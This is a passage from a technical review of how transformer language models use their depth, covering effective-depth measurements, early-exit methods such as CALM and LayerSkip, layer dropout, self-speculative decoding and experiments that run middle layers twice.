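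Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the comparison to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. One of their measures of effective depth is the layer at which contributions switch from erasing the residual stream to strengthening it. In the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, this was layer 43 on HellaSwag and AIME24 and layer 46 on GSM8K. Models trained to write long chains of thought used no more depth per token than their base models, so their better reasoning probably comes from writing more tokens.

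Other measures were less stable, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. For a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, one based on the logit lens gave an effective depth of layer 20 on HellaSwag, layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on AIME24. These three benchmarks also differ in many ways besides difficulty.

Deeper models seem to spread similar computations over more layers. Csordás and colleagues trained a linear map from each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B to each of the 48 layers of Qwen2.5-14B, then measured how accurately each map predicted the larger model's stream. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, though they tested only this pair of models. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) found that computations stretched across layers in a similar way in small transformers of different depths trained on the same artificial data, but performance suffered below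 a minimum depth.

The extra layers are still useful. Csordás and colleagues found that among 132 open base models, deeper ones scored higher even after controlling for width. A model can benefit from finer adjustments without learning any new kind of computation.

### Cases where depth does vary

The best evidence that pretrained models adapt their depth comes from a more tightly controlled task. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short family stories. In one, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model had to complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with a single word. There were 100 stories at each length, from two to ten relationships, so the number of steps varied while the form of the answer stayed the same.

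In some larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, logit-lens accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference and did poorly overall. To find when information moved between tokens, Curth and colleagues also changed one relationship in a story, then restored the original vector at a single token and layer and checked whether the original answer came back. With longer chains, information generally began to move earlier, which left more layers for combining it. These tests used at most 30 stories per condition.

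Training on the task made the adaptation clearer. After Curth and colleagues updated all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, the answers to harder stories became readable in later layers. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on chains longer than those in training. Models with small updates to attention alone kept their language ability and handled longer chains. Their answers became readable at about the same depth whatever the chain length, though they used more layers to move information between tokens for harder stories. Keeping general language ability may limit how far the layers can specialise.

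Csordás and colleagues likewise found that small models trained from scratch on arithmetic used more depth for later steps, whereas fine-tuning a pretrained Llama on arithmetic made only a marginal difference. Transformers can evidently learn to use depth this way, even if ordinary pretraining does little to encourage it. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) offers a theory in which extra depth helps only if the result of one layer changes which information the next layer should retrieve. On tasks built to have this property, deep transformers learned the strategy the theory predicts.

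Depth also varies between tokens in ordinary text. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* to find the first layer at which the model's eventual choice ranked top. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, both with 32 layers, this happened around layer 5 for words like "the" and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. When Pythia recalled a fact three tokens long, the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Averaging over a whole answer, as Hu and colleagues did, would hide these differences.

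Some of the early success with common words is luck. The ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75 per cent of Pythia's top guesses at the first layer, and about 80 per cent of those guesses later changed. A model whose default guess is "the" will often be right early by chance. Gupta and colleagues found the same ordering of word types when they recorded the last time a token became the top guess, so luck isn't the whole explanation. But both measures require the final prediction, which a model that stops at layer 5 doesn't have.

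### Weighing the explanations

Liu and colleagues tried to distinguish between composition, refinement and averaging by measuring how far each layer turned the residual stream. In Pythia-410M, each middle layer turned the stream by a similar small amount for 99.6 per cent of tokens. The other 0.4 per cent mostly stopped changing early, and the ones the team inspected were the first tokens of documents. This result counts against composition as the main use of the middle layers. It doesn't contradict Gupta and colleagues, because the stream can keep turning after the top-ranked token stops changing.

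Refinement and averaging would make loss fall at different rates as a model gets deeper. Under averaging, each of ℓ layers estimates the whole update with an independent error and contributes 1/ℓ of the total, so the combined error shrinks as 1/√ℓ. Near the optimum, loss depends on the square of the error, so the part of the loss due to limited depth falls as 1/ℓ. Under refinement, the layers take small steps along a smooth path. Each step has an error of about 1/ℓ², the combined error is about 1/ℓ^(3/2), and this part of the loss falls as 1/ℓ³.

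Liu and colleagues fitted about 200 results from the Chinchilla family of language models and found an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, close to the prediction for averaging. Successive updates also pointed in largely unrelated directions, which doesn't look like a smooth path. This evidence is indirect because they assumed the form of the loss equation. A smooth process can also give an exponent near 1 if training is incomplete.

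A possible compromise is that groups of layers have different jobs and averaging happens within each group. This seems to fit the evidence so far best. It fits the stages that Lad and colleagues described, and it explains why a model can still work after losing one middle layer but not after having all its middle layers replaced by copies of a single layer.

Averaging allows for some adaptive depth. If the error shrinks as 1/√n with n layers, a prediction with three times the margin over the next-best option could tolerate three times the error, and so need only a ninth as many layers. But any layers from the same group would work, so searching for the particular program that suits a question would gain little.

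Training also affects how much late layers matter. In controlled experiments, *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that deeper pre-norm models made poorer use of their layers. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) compared a conventional 1.7-billion-parameter model with models grown during training by repeatedly inserting copies of middle layers. On a synthetic reasoning task, the conventional model neared its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models' accuracy kept rising up to the last layer. The better of the paper's two growth methods matched the conventional model's loss on held-out text and raised accuracy on maths word problems from 13.8 to 18.6 per cent.

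So pre-norm does not necessarily make a model's late layers ineffective. But the same experiments cast doubt on the proposed mechanism. *The Curse of Depth* proposes multiplying the output of layer l's normalisation by 1/√l to limit the growth of the residual stream. In Kapl and colleagues' models, this made late layers matter even less, although it improved scores on the synthetic reasoning tasks.

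Normalisation has clearer effects in extremely deep models. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), pre-norm models stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512, while models with the 1/√l remedy got worse beyond 96. Chen and Wei built a post-norm model with a strengthened shortcut around each attention and feed-forward part. It outperformed pre-norm at every depth from 64 to 1,024 such parts, especially in maths and code. Most current models have far fewer than 256 layers. Csordás and colleagues found the late layers of Llama-3.1-70B about as important as the early ones for the current token, so it would be wrong to assume that late layers do almost nothing.

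### From redundant layers to easy inputs

It is tempting to conclude from all this redundancy that easy inputs need fewer layers. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. Layers that a model can lose on average do little for the current prediction.
2. Some predictions settle well before the last layer.
3. The predictions that settle early belong to easy inputs.
4. Stopping early on one token does not harm the rest of the answer.

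In the skip experiments, skipping late layers changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping early ones, though the top-ranked answer often stayed the same. This contradicts the claim that expendable layers do little for the current prediction. A layer with no average effect on accuracy can also still affect the answers to individual questions, as with model B in the earlier ten-question example.

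The evidence is better that predictions settle early, at least for common words and the later tokens of a fact. However, Gupta and colleagues found that 60 to 80 per cent of the earliest top predictions eventually changed. Knowing that some early predictions are correct also doesn't provide a way to recognise them.

Easy and hard tokens differ widely in how early they settle, but it is less certain that easy and hard questions do. Curth and colleagues found differences between questions in some larger models on one artificial task, while Csordás and colleagues and Hu and colleagues found none on standard benchmarks. Even when a question is easy, the first token of its answer may need most of the layers. Choosing a depth for each token therefore has more potential than choosing one for each question.

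The weak effect of late layers on future tokens suggests that a model could skip them for one token without disrupting the next. But Csordás and colleagues measured this effect on fixed text. When a model writes its own text, skipping a layer can change which token it chooses, and every later token then depends on that choice. This may partly explain why removing just one or two layers did so much damage to the long chains of thought that Wang and colleagues tested.

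## Stopping early, and training a model to tolerate missing layers

Early exit is the most direct way to turn early-settling predictions into saved computation. The model runs its layers in the usual order, stops after one of them and reads the prediction from there. A 28-layer model that exits halfway runs layers 0 to 13 and skips layers 14 to 27. Unlike static removal, early exit can stop at a different layer for each token. (For reasoning models, the term sometimes means cutting off a chain of thought, which saves tokens but doesn't change the depth.)

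An early exit needs a way to read a prediction from the residual stream at an intermediate layer and a rule for when to trust it. The rule can't compare the early prediction with the final one, because that would require running the layers the exit is meant to skip.

### Stopping rules

The first stopping rules for transformers were mostly for BERT-style classifiers, which give each input a single label. *DeeBERT* (2020) attaches small classifiers to the intermediate layers. According to *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks for Natural Language Processing* (2022), the model stops at the first classifier whose output entropy is below a fixed threshold. Entropy, −Σ p log p, is low when one label has most of the probability. With two labels, probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.20, while 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.67. With a threshold of 0.3, the model would stop only in the first case.

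*BERT Loses Patience* (2020) proposed PABEE, a rule that stops the model once the classifiers at several successive layers have given the same answer. This made an ALBERT model (a compact relative of BERT) faster and more accurate. Accuracy can rise because later layers sometimes overturn a correct answer. The rule needs a fairly deep model, since a shallow one has few layers left to skip by the time the classifiers agree.

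A third approach trains a separate classifier to decide when to stop. *Depth-Adaptive Transformer* (2019) did this for each token of a translation. After each layer, the classifier computed sigmoid(w·h + b) from the token's current vector h, and the model stopped if the result exceeded a threshold tuned on validation data. Another version used the first layer's output to choose the exit layer in advance.

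Confidence is an unreliable signal for when to exit in the earliest layers. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) found that 32-layer models were often overconfident in wrong answers at those layers, so it allowed exits only from layer 16 onwards.

### CALM: a threshold for every token

When a model generates text, exiting early means choosing a layer to stop at for every token, and each mistake becomes part of the text the model continues from. Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) developed CALM for this case in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*. They used T5, in which one stack of layers (the encoder) processes the prompt and another (the decoder) generates the output. Only the eight-layer decoder exited early. During training, they applied the prediction loss after every decoder layer, with more weight on later layers, so even the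 first layer learned to produce a usable prediction.

At each layer, CALM computes a confidence score and stops if the score reaches a threshold λ. If no layer reaches it, the token runs through the whole decoder. Schuster and colleagues tried three scores:

- the gap between the two highest token probabilities;
- the cosine similarity between the layer's output and the previous layer's output;
- the output of a linear classifier trained to predict whether the current top token matches the full model's.

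The probability gap saved the most layers. An error early in a text can affect more of what follows, so they also made the threshold strict at first and looser later:

λ(t) = 0.9λ + 0.1·e^(−τt/N)

Here t is the token's position, N the maximum output length and τ the speed at which the threshold relaxes. The following example uses invented numbers for one token:

| Layer | Most likely token | Second most likely | Gap |
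|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "the", 0.30 | "a", 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 2 | "river", 0.48 | "the", 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 3 | "river", 0.85 | "stream", 0.07 | 0.78 |
| 4 | "river", 0.93 | "stream", 0.03 | 0.90 |

With λ = 0.8, τ = 4 and N = 100, the threshold is 0.82 at the start of the text (t = 0), so the token would exit after layer 4. Halfway through (t = 50), the threshold is 0.73 and the token would exit after layer 3. A rule that required the same top token from three successive layers would stop after layer 4 in both places. Both rules would still stop early if layer 8 would have changed the answer to "stream".

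CALM sets λ by a statistical test, so that the average loss in quality stays within a chosen limit:

1. Choose a tolerance δ for the average loss and an acceptable probability ε that the guarantee fails. Schuster and colleagues set ε to 5 per cent.
2. Run n calibration prompts both at full depth and with a strict threshold. Compute the average difference Ê between the outputs, on a scale from 0 to 1.
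3. If Ê is below δ, compute p = exp(−2n(δ − Ê)²). This is an upper limit on the probability of seeing so small a difference if the true average exceeded δ.
4. If p is at most ε, accept the threshold, lower it slightly and test again. At the first failure, go back to the last accepted threshold.

With 1,000 prompts, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, a threshold passes only if the measured difference is at most 0.061, though the paper's experiments used a somewhat tighter formula. The difference can be between the early-exit text and the full model's text, which requires no reference answers, or it can be the loss in quality, measured against reference answers.

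The guarantee holds only on average, so a tolerance of 0.1 would allow one output in ten to be completely different from the full model's. It also applies only to prompts drawn from the same source as the calibration prompts. *Fast and Robust Early-Exiting Framework for Autoregressive Language Models* (2023) instead updates the threshold during use, by recording how confident the early predictions were and whether they matched the full model's.

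With a tolerance of 0.1 for differences from the full model's text, CALM used an average of 5.73 of the eight layers for news summaries, 3.35 for translation and 1.65 for short answers about a passage. The estimated speedups were 1.4, 2.0 and 1.6 times. Using fewer layers didn't always reduce the arithmetic, because computing the probability gap requires a score for every token in the vocabulary at each layer. For the summaries, this more than doubled the decoder's total arithmetic. The model still ran faster because the hardware could compute the scores while running the next layer. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Kaplan, 2026) estimates that scoring the vocabulary once in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters takes about as much computation as running five layers, so checking after every layer of that model would be wasteful.

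CALM fills the missing cache entries by copying the token's exit state into the layers it missed, which compute their own keys and values from it. Schuster and colleagues measured the damage with an oracle that stopped each token at the first layer whose top token matched the full model's, so any change in the text could come only from the copied states. The summaries scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference, compared with 38.32 at full depth. When they copied the exit layer's keys and values directly, the score fell to 23.02, presumably because each layer's attention only works well with keys and values from its own matrices.

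The same oracle used 1.53 layers per token, far fewer than the calibrated rule. Part of that gap comes from the safety margin in the calibration, and the rest arises because the rule has no access to the full model's prediction.

### Training with layers missing

CALM relied on a model trained to make predictions from every decoder layer. Layer dropout is another way to prepare a model for missing layers. It skips random layers during training, so the remaining ones can't learn to depend on any particular layer.

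Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019), in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, introduced a version called LayerDrop. They skipped each layer with probability p (usually 0.2) during training and afterwards deleted every other layer. An average of N(1 − p) of N layers run during training, so p = 0.5 would match a plan to delete half of them, but the models tolerated more removal than this average suggests. A 16-layer language model cut to eight layers had a validation perplexity of 20.78, and further fine-tuning improved it only to 20.56. Models trained without LayerDrop performed poorly after the same kind of cut.

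But LayerDrop did not make early exit safe. Fan and colleagues found that removing adjacent layers hurt the model much more than removing scattered ones, and that removing the last half was particularly harmful. Without those layers, the model could no longer turn its residual stream into a prediction over the vocabulary.

Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *LayerSkip*, adapted layer dropout to early exit with two changes. The first was to make the dropout rate rise with depth. With L layers numbered from 0, the rate for layer l at training step t is

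p(l, t) = S(t) · (2^(l/(L−1)) − 1) · p_max

For a 32-layer model with p_max = 0.1, training never skips the first layer, skips a middle layer about 4 per cent of the time and skips the last layer 10 per cent of the time. S(t) stays at 1 if the model is already pretrained, and rises during training if the model starts from scratch.

The second change was a shared exit loss:

J = Σ w(t, l) · CE(g(h(l+1)), next token)

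CE is the usual next-token loss, and g is the model's final normalisation and output matrix, which all exits share. The weights w add up to 1 and are larger for later layers. Including every layer in the loss at every step slowed training and made the last layer less accurate, so each step included only some of them.

Elhoushi and colleagues applied this recipe to pretrained Llama models, training Llama-2-7B on another 52 billion tokens and Llama-3-8B on another 419 billion. Each cell below gives the ordinary model's result, then the retrained model's. Natural Questions is a set of factual questions that the model answers in its own words.

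| Model | Exit after | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Layer 16 of 32 | 1,900 → 8.12 | 38.9% → 40.2% | 0.06% → 4.07% |
| Llama-2-7B | Last layer | 4.32 → 4.30 | 46.0% → 43.1% | 25.1% → 23.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | Layer 16 of 32 | 110,000 → 12.2 | 27.6% → 38.1% | 0% → 4.63% |
| Llama-3-8B | Last layer | 5.63 → 5.38 | 66.5% → 60.5% | 30.3% → 27.5% |

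At its middle layer, the ordinary Llama-2-7B produces almost unusable next-token predictions, yet it still picks the right one of MMLU's four options well above chance. The retraining made the middle layer's predictions readable, but the model could still barely answer factual questions from that layer. It also lowered Llama-3-8B's MMLU score by six points when all layers were used.

Ordinary training seems to make it harder to read predictions from a model's middle layers. When Elhoushi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on increasing amounts of text, perplexity fell at the last layer but rose sharply at the middle layer. Layer dropout reduced the rise, and the exit loss prevented it. The researchers suspect that Llama 3's middle layers are harder to read than Llama 2's because Llama 3 was trained on more tokens.

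Large language models are now rarely trained with layer dropout. Dropout was originally meant to prevent overfitting, and these models have little chance of overfitting because they are usually trained on each text only once. In *Don't Drop Dropout*, Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026) argue for bringing it back, based on more than 2,400 training runs with models of up to 8.2 billion parameters. A dropout rate of 10 per cent raised the validation loss of a 271-million-parameter model from 2.29 to 2.37, but with better dropout schedules, models reached a similar or lower loss with up to 25 per cent less training computation. The recommended rate rises with depth and falls during training, whereas *LayerSkip* raised it over time for new models. A model's average dropout rate also predicted how well it tolerated early exits and skipped layers, which is good evidence that much of this tolerance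 comes from training.

### Drafting with early layers and checking with the rest

Even after retraining, a plain exit gives poor text. When the retrained Llama-2-7B stopped after layer 8, it wrote news summaries 3.7 times as fast as the ordinary model, but its score on ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, fell from 0.079 to 0.012. LayerSkip therefore also has a mode in which the early layers only propose tokens. This is self-speculative decoding:

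1. The first E layers write a draft of several tokens, one at a time.
2. The remaining layers process the whole draft in a single pass, which gives the full model's prediction at each position.
3. The program keeps the draft up to the first disagreement, puts the full model's token there and starts a new draft.

For a single user, moving a layer's weights into the processor's fast memory usually takes longer than computing with them. The checking pass moves the later layers' weights once for the entire draft, so it is faster than generating the same tokens one by one. It also continues from the early layers' saved results and computes the later layers' keys and values, so the cache has no gaps.

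If the full model always picks its most likely token, drafting doesn't change the final text. The first draft token is kept only if the full model would have picked it. The second is then checked the same way, with the correct text before it, and so on. If the model exits early without this check, a wrong token stays in the text and affects everything after it.

The same guarantee is possible when the model samples tokens. Let q(x) be the probability of token x under the early layers and p(x) its probability under the full model. The program keeps a draft token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)). *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) proves that the resulting tokens follow exactly the full model's distribution.

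The program drafts and accepts token x with a probability equal to the smaller of p(x) and q(x). If p(x) is larger, replacements add the missing p(x) − q(x). Otherwise, x is never used as a replacement. Either way, x appears with probability p(x). Suppose, for example, that the early layers give token A a probability of 0.9 and token B 0.1, while the full model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The program keeps two-thirds of the drafted As, so A appears with probability 0.6. It keeps every drafted B and replaces every rejected A with B, so B appears with probability 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. A plain early exit would output A 90 per cent of the time. The proof works for any draft distribution, and *LoopSpec* (2026) uses it for models trained to repeat layers.

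On the news summaries, self-speculative decoding restored the ROUGE-2 score to 0.078 and ran 1.86 times as fast as ordinary generation. The full model accepted 69 per cent of the draft tokens.

But the check preserves the output of the retrained model, which may be worse than the original. On a task of turning requests into a structured format, ordinary fine-tuning gave 85.9 per cent exact matches. The LayerSkip version with the check scored 82.9 per cent, whether it drafted with 6, 12 or 18 of its 24 layers. Stopping at those layers without the check scored 62.9, 79.4 and 83.3 per cent respectively.

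*Draft & Verify* (2023) drafts without any retraining by skipping some of the model's middle layers. In Elhoushi and colleagues' comparison on Llama-2-13B, this was slower than LayerSkip on one summarisation task (1.56 against 1.81 times the ordinary speed) and faster on another (1.48 against 1.34). *KnapSpec* (2026) describes later methods that choose which layers to skip based on the text. Because the full model checks the draft, a poor choice of layers slows generation but can't make the answer worse. But the full model still processes every token it keeps, so the speedup doesn't show that those tokens needed fewer layers.

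*N-vium* (2026) defines the model's prediction as a mixture of the predictions at several exits, so a token from an early exit is an exact sample from the model. The model has to be specially trained, and the method does not guarantee exact samples from an existing model.

### Skipping layers in a decoder-only model

Early exit is harder in most current language models because they have no separate encoder. Glavas, Chataoui and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dynamic layer selection in decoder-only transformers* that the encoder in a model like CALM's has already processed the whole input before the first decoder layer runs. They tested early exit and layer skipping on OPT-1.3B, a 24-layer decoder-only model, after fine-tuning it to follow instructions. They always ran the prompt through every layer and used fewer layers only for the generated tokens.

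For the same number of skipped layers, spacing the skips evenly left the final residual stream closer to the full model's than stopping early did. Stopping early kept the intermediate states more accurate on average, because the layers before the stopping point ran normally, but it concentrated the error in the last layers, where the model makes its prediction.

They then tested whether a small controller could decide which layers to skip for each token. Each controller was a single linear layer that took the token's hidden state as input. For comparison, they trained the same controllers on a constant input, which let them learn only how often to skip each layer. Both versions gave the same trade-off between quality and compute, within statistical error, so using the hidden state had no measurable benefit.

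Training the controllers had also changed the model's own weights, which might have made the hidden states harder to use. Glavas and colleagues therefore repeated the test on a smaller OPT model, which they had trained with layer dropout and then frozen. The hidden state again gave no clear benefit, except perhaps when about 16 of the 24 layers ran. They tested only this simple design, so larger routers might do better. But the constant input is an important control, because earlier studies had compared their controllers with random or fixed skipping, which could not show whether a controller chose well for each token or only on average.

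An oracle that chose the number of layers for each prompt did far better. Glavas and colleagues generated answers to each prompt with 4, 8, 12 and all 24 layers, and the oracle picked among them using their ROUGE-L scores against a reference answer. The four-layer version averaged 0.249 and the full model 0.342. The oracle matched the full model with an average of 5.6 layers, 23.3 per cent of the total, and chose the four-layer version for 69.6 per cent of prompts.

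Much of this advantage could be luck. Even when the oracle was allowed to use all 24 layers for every prompt, it chose a shortened version more than 68 per cent of the time. If all four versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, it would choose a shortened one 75 per cent of the time.

Glavas and colleagues recognised this problem and built a second oracle, which could choose the best answer for each prompt but could not save layers on one prompt to spend on another. At a budget of eight layers, the first oracle beat the second by more than the second beat the plain eight-layer version. The researchers concluded that giving some prompts more layers has a real benefit. However, the second oracle had only two answers to choose from at that budget, while the first had four, so luck could explain part of the first oracle's lead over the second.

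### How much room current models leave

Newer models may be less suited to early exit. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested several generations of models without retraining them. They used an oracle that stopped when the scores for all possible next tokens were similar enough to the full model's. For each model, they set the required similarity to skip as many layers as possible without losing more than five percentage points of accuracy:

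| Model | Layers skipped on MMLU | Layers skipped on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

The trend isn't uniform, since GPT-OSS-20B is newer than Llama 3 and did best. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feed-forward weights for each token. Wei and colleagues concluded that such models are generally less suited to early exit than ordinary ones, but their direct comparison used only one model of each kind. Their evidence on training is more consistent. Across saved versions of Pythia-12B, the middle layers' predictions became less similar to the final ones as pretraining went on, which agrees with the LayerSkip experiment. An instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B also settled in later layers than its base version.

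Early exit could save more than these percentages suggest. The test applies an output matrix trained for the last layer to middle layers, and it requires similar scores across the whole vocabulary, although an exit needs only the right token. In an example from *LayerSkip*, an ordinary Llama-1-7B completing one short program settled on its tokens after an average of 23.45 of 32 layers. Stopping as soon as each token was settled would have saved about 26 per cent of the layers. *Early Exit Is a Natural Capability in Transformer-based Models* (2024) likewise found that tokens in Llama-2 chat models could exit early without special training. Special training makes these early choices easier to read and can make more of them available earlier.

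A small trained readout can recover many of these choices while the model stays frozen. Kaplan fitted one matrix and an offset to the middle layer of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B, much as the tuned lens does. An early token counted as acceptable if it was among the full model's most likely tokens that together hold 90 per cent of the probability. For each type of text, Kaplan chose the lowest confidence threshold at which 90 per cent of early tokens were acceptable. The threshold was 0.30 for arithmetic word problems, where 96.4 per cent of tokens could exit halfway. For explanations of everyday topics, it was 0.89 in English, where 21.8 per cent could exit, and 0.98 in Chinese, where 7.6 per cent could.

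The readout also depended on the type of text. In a smaller Qwen model, a readout fitted to English prose gave acceptable tokens 66 per cent of the time on prose but only 17 per cent on code. A readout fitted to prose, code and information extraction together did about as well on each type as one fitted to that type alone.

Early exit does much worse on arithmetic when measured by correct answers. Kaplan tested three models on 60 new word problems. At full depth, all three solved every problem, but with early exit they solved only between 10 and 28, even though arithmetic had scored best on the token-level measure. That measure weights every token equally, and most of a worked solution is predictable wording. It also allows one in ten early tokens to be unacceptable, which could mean about five in a 50-token solution, and a single wrong digit is enough to make the answer wrong.

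## Running layers a second time

Repeating layers uses more computation, unlike removing layers or exiting early, in the hope that the model will do better on tasks with several steps, such as maths. The simplest method runs the same block of layers twice for every input. Like static removal, it replaces the standard pass with a single altered program. A gain would show that the trained order of layers isn't the best one on average, but showing that different questions need different depths would take a separate search for each question.

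### What the second pass adds

One run of a layer turns the residual stream h into h + f(h), and a second run turns that into

h + f(h) + f(h + f(h))

For a block of several layers, f is the total the block adds in one run. The second run uses the same weights, but its update can differ from the first because the input has changed.

Suppose the stream is a single number, currently 1, and the later layers work best when they receive 10. The layer adds 4 each time it runs:

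| Passes | Stream | Distance from 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 13 | 3 |

The second pass reduces the error, and the third overshoots. A constant update like this can occur in a pre-norm model. If the residual stream gets longer without changing direction, the layer adds the same vector again. The example also shows why repeating a layer can help with one question and hurt with another. If the later layers worked best with an input of 6 instead of 10, the second pass would increase the error from 1 to 3.

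Repeating a layer would be safe if its updates shrank as the stream approached the right value. If the layer adds f(h) = (10 − h)/2 to the stream h, successive passes starting from 1 give 5.5, 7.75 and 8.875, approaching 10 without overshooting. More generally, near a value h* where the layer adds nothing, each pass multiplies the stream's distance from h* by 1 + f′(h*). The stream settles at h* if this factor is between −1 and 1, and moves away if it is larger than 1. Ordinary training does not push a layer to have such a stable point, because the layer never receives its own output.

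### Ng's duplicated layers

Much of the current interest in repeating layers without training comes from a blogger's experiment. In *LLM Neuroanatomy*, Ng (2026) described a version of Qwen2-72B that ran a block of seven middle layers twice. In mid-2024 it reached first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking based on six benchmarks. Ng had chosen the block using a few hard maths questions and items from EQ-Bench, a test of judging emotions in social situations. Neither was part of the leaderboard, so the choice of block had carried over to new tasks.

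In a sequel, *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, Ng tried to repeat the result on Qwen3.5-27B, a newer model with 64 layers. The search had three stages:

1. Run each contiguous block of layers twice and score the model on 16 maths questions and 16 emotion items.
2. Try more elaborate programs: single layers run up to eight times, combinations of several blocks, and the most promising of two million candidates ranked by a trained predictor.
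3. Test 397 of the best programs again, on 120 maths questions and 139 emotion items.

Only four programs survived the last stage, in the sense that no other program scored higher in total for the same or less extra computation. Each of them repeats a single block. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| Layers run twice | Extra layer runs | Change in maths score | Change in emotion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1.6% | +0.018 | +0.095 |
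| 31–33 | 4.7% | +0.021 | +0.097 |
| 30–34 | 7.8% | +0.028 | +0.098 |
| 26–33 | 12.5% | +0.028 | +0.101 |

The maths gains are small. On 120 questions, a gain of 0.018 is worth about two correct answers, and choosing the best of 397 programs on the same questions could produce a gain that size by luck. The best block had gained 0.120 on the original 16 questions.

The emotion gains are more convincing because they are larger and almost equal for all four blocks. But all four blocks contain layer 33, so the gains are closer to one result than to four. A 16-item test is evidently a poor guide to which layers are worth repeating. In the sweep of single layers, the largest gain on the 16 emotion items was 0.013, for layer 27, so running layer 33 twice gained at most that much. On the 139 items, it gained 0.095.

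Ng interprets the results as evidence of circuits, which are groups of adjacent layers that carry out a complete operation and work only as a unit. This interpretation fits Qwen2-72B, where repeating a single layer almost never helped. It fits Qwen3.5-27B less well, because repeating layer 33 alone gives 94 per cent of the emotion gain from repeating the eight-layer block.

Ng also suggests in the same post that middle layers can be repeated because they read and write the same kind of representation. He compared the model's states for four sentences, a fact and a line of poetry, each in English and Chinese. Between about layer 10 and layer 50, the states for a sentence and its translation were more alike than those for different sentences in the same language. In the first and last few layers, language mattered more. If a block's output resembles its usual input, running the block again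 on that output should do little damage. Four sentences are very little evidence, but other measurements also support the idea.

### Replications with few questions

Hobbyists soon tried other models. A Hacker News post titled *Duplicate 3 layers in a 24B LLM, logical deduction .22→.76. No training* reports results for Devstral-24B with layers 12 to 14 run twice. Out of 50 questions per benchmark, the number of correct answers rose from 11 to 38 on logical deduction, from 24 to 32 on GSM8K, and from 36 to 39 on a test of writing short Python programs.

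The last two gains are small enough to be chance. The GSM8K score rose by 16 percentage points, but with 50 questions each score has a standard error of about seven points. The standard error of the difference would be about ten points if the scores were independent, and it is somewhat smaller because both versions answered the same questions. The jump in logical deduction is far too large to be chance, but it may not reflect better deduction. The standard pass scored 22 per cent on multiple-choice questions, which is close to guessing and odd for a model of this size. It may often have reached the right answer but not stated it in the form the marking program expected, and the repeat may have fixed the form. Comparing the wording of the wrong answers before and after the change would show whether this happened.

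*One Layer, +12%* describes a scan of 667 configurations of the much smaller Qwen3-4B, again with 16 maths and 16 emotion items. On a 16-question test, each answer is worth more than six percentage points. If every configuration had a 1 per cent chance of gaining two answers by luck, about seven of the 667 would do so. The top-scoring configuration therefore needs to be tested again on new questions before its score can be trusted.

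Štefánik and colleagues ran a stronger test of a fixed repeat. They turned ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles about coloured grids, into multiple-choice questions in text form, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right grid under each of three orderings of the options. On 177 puzzles not used to choose the programs, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 27.1 per cent with a standard pass. Repeating layers 15 to 18 of its 28 for every puzzle raised the score to 44.6 per cent.

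That is a large gain on a decent sample, but the starting point was low, since the best simple guessing rule scored 22 per cent. The scoring also rewards consistency, so part of the gain could come from answers that depend less on the order of the options. The benefit remained when the model reasoned first. With 256 tokens of reasoning, it scored 35 per cent with the standard pass and 47 per cent with the repeat, on 60 puzzles from the set used for choosing programs.

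### Early layers or middle layers

Ng, and Štefánik and colleagues, got their best results with middle layers. In *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) recommend repeating one of the first layers instead. They tested four Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters on ten tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests. In each model, they duplicated one layer at a time, adding between 1 and 16 copies. They call these attention layers, but their estimate of the added time, up to 1/N for a model of N layers, is consistent with duplicating a whole layer.

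Adding one copy of a layer in the first tenth of the model raised scores by an average of 8.8 per cent. Copying middle layers had mixed results, and copying late layers mostly lowered scores. In less extensive tests, copying the first layer raised scores by 8.4 per cent for Pythia-6.9B and 6.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B.

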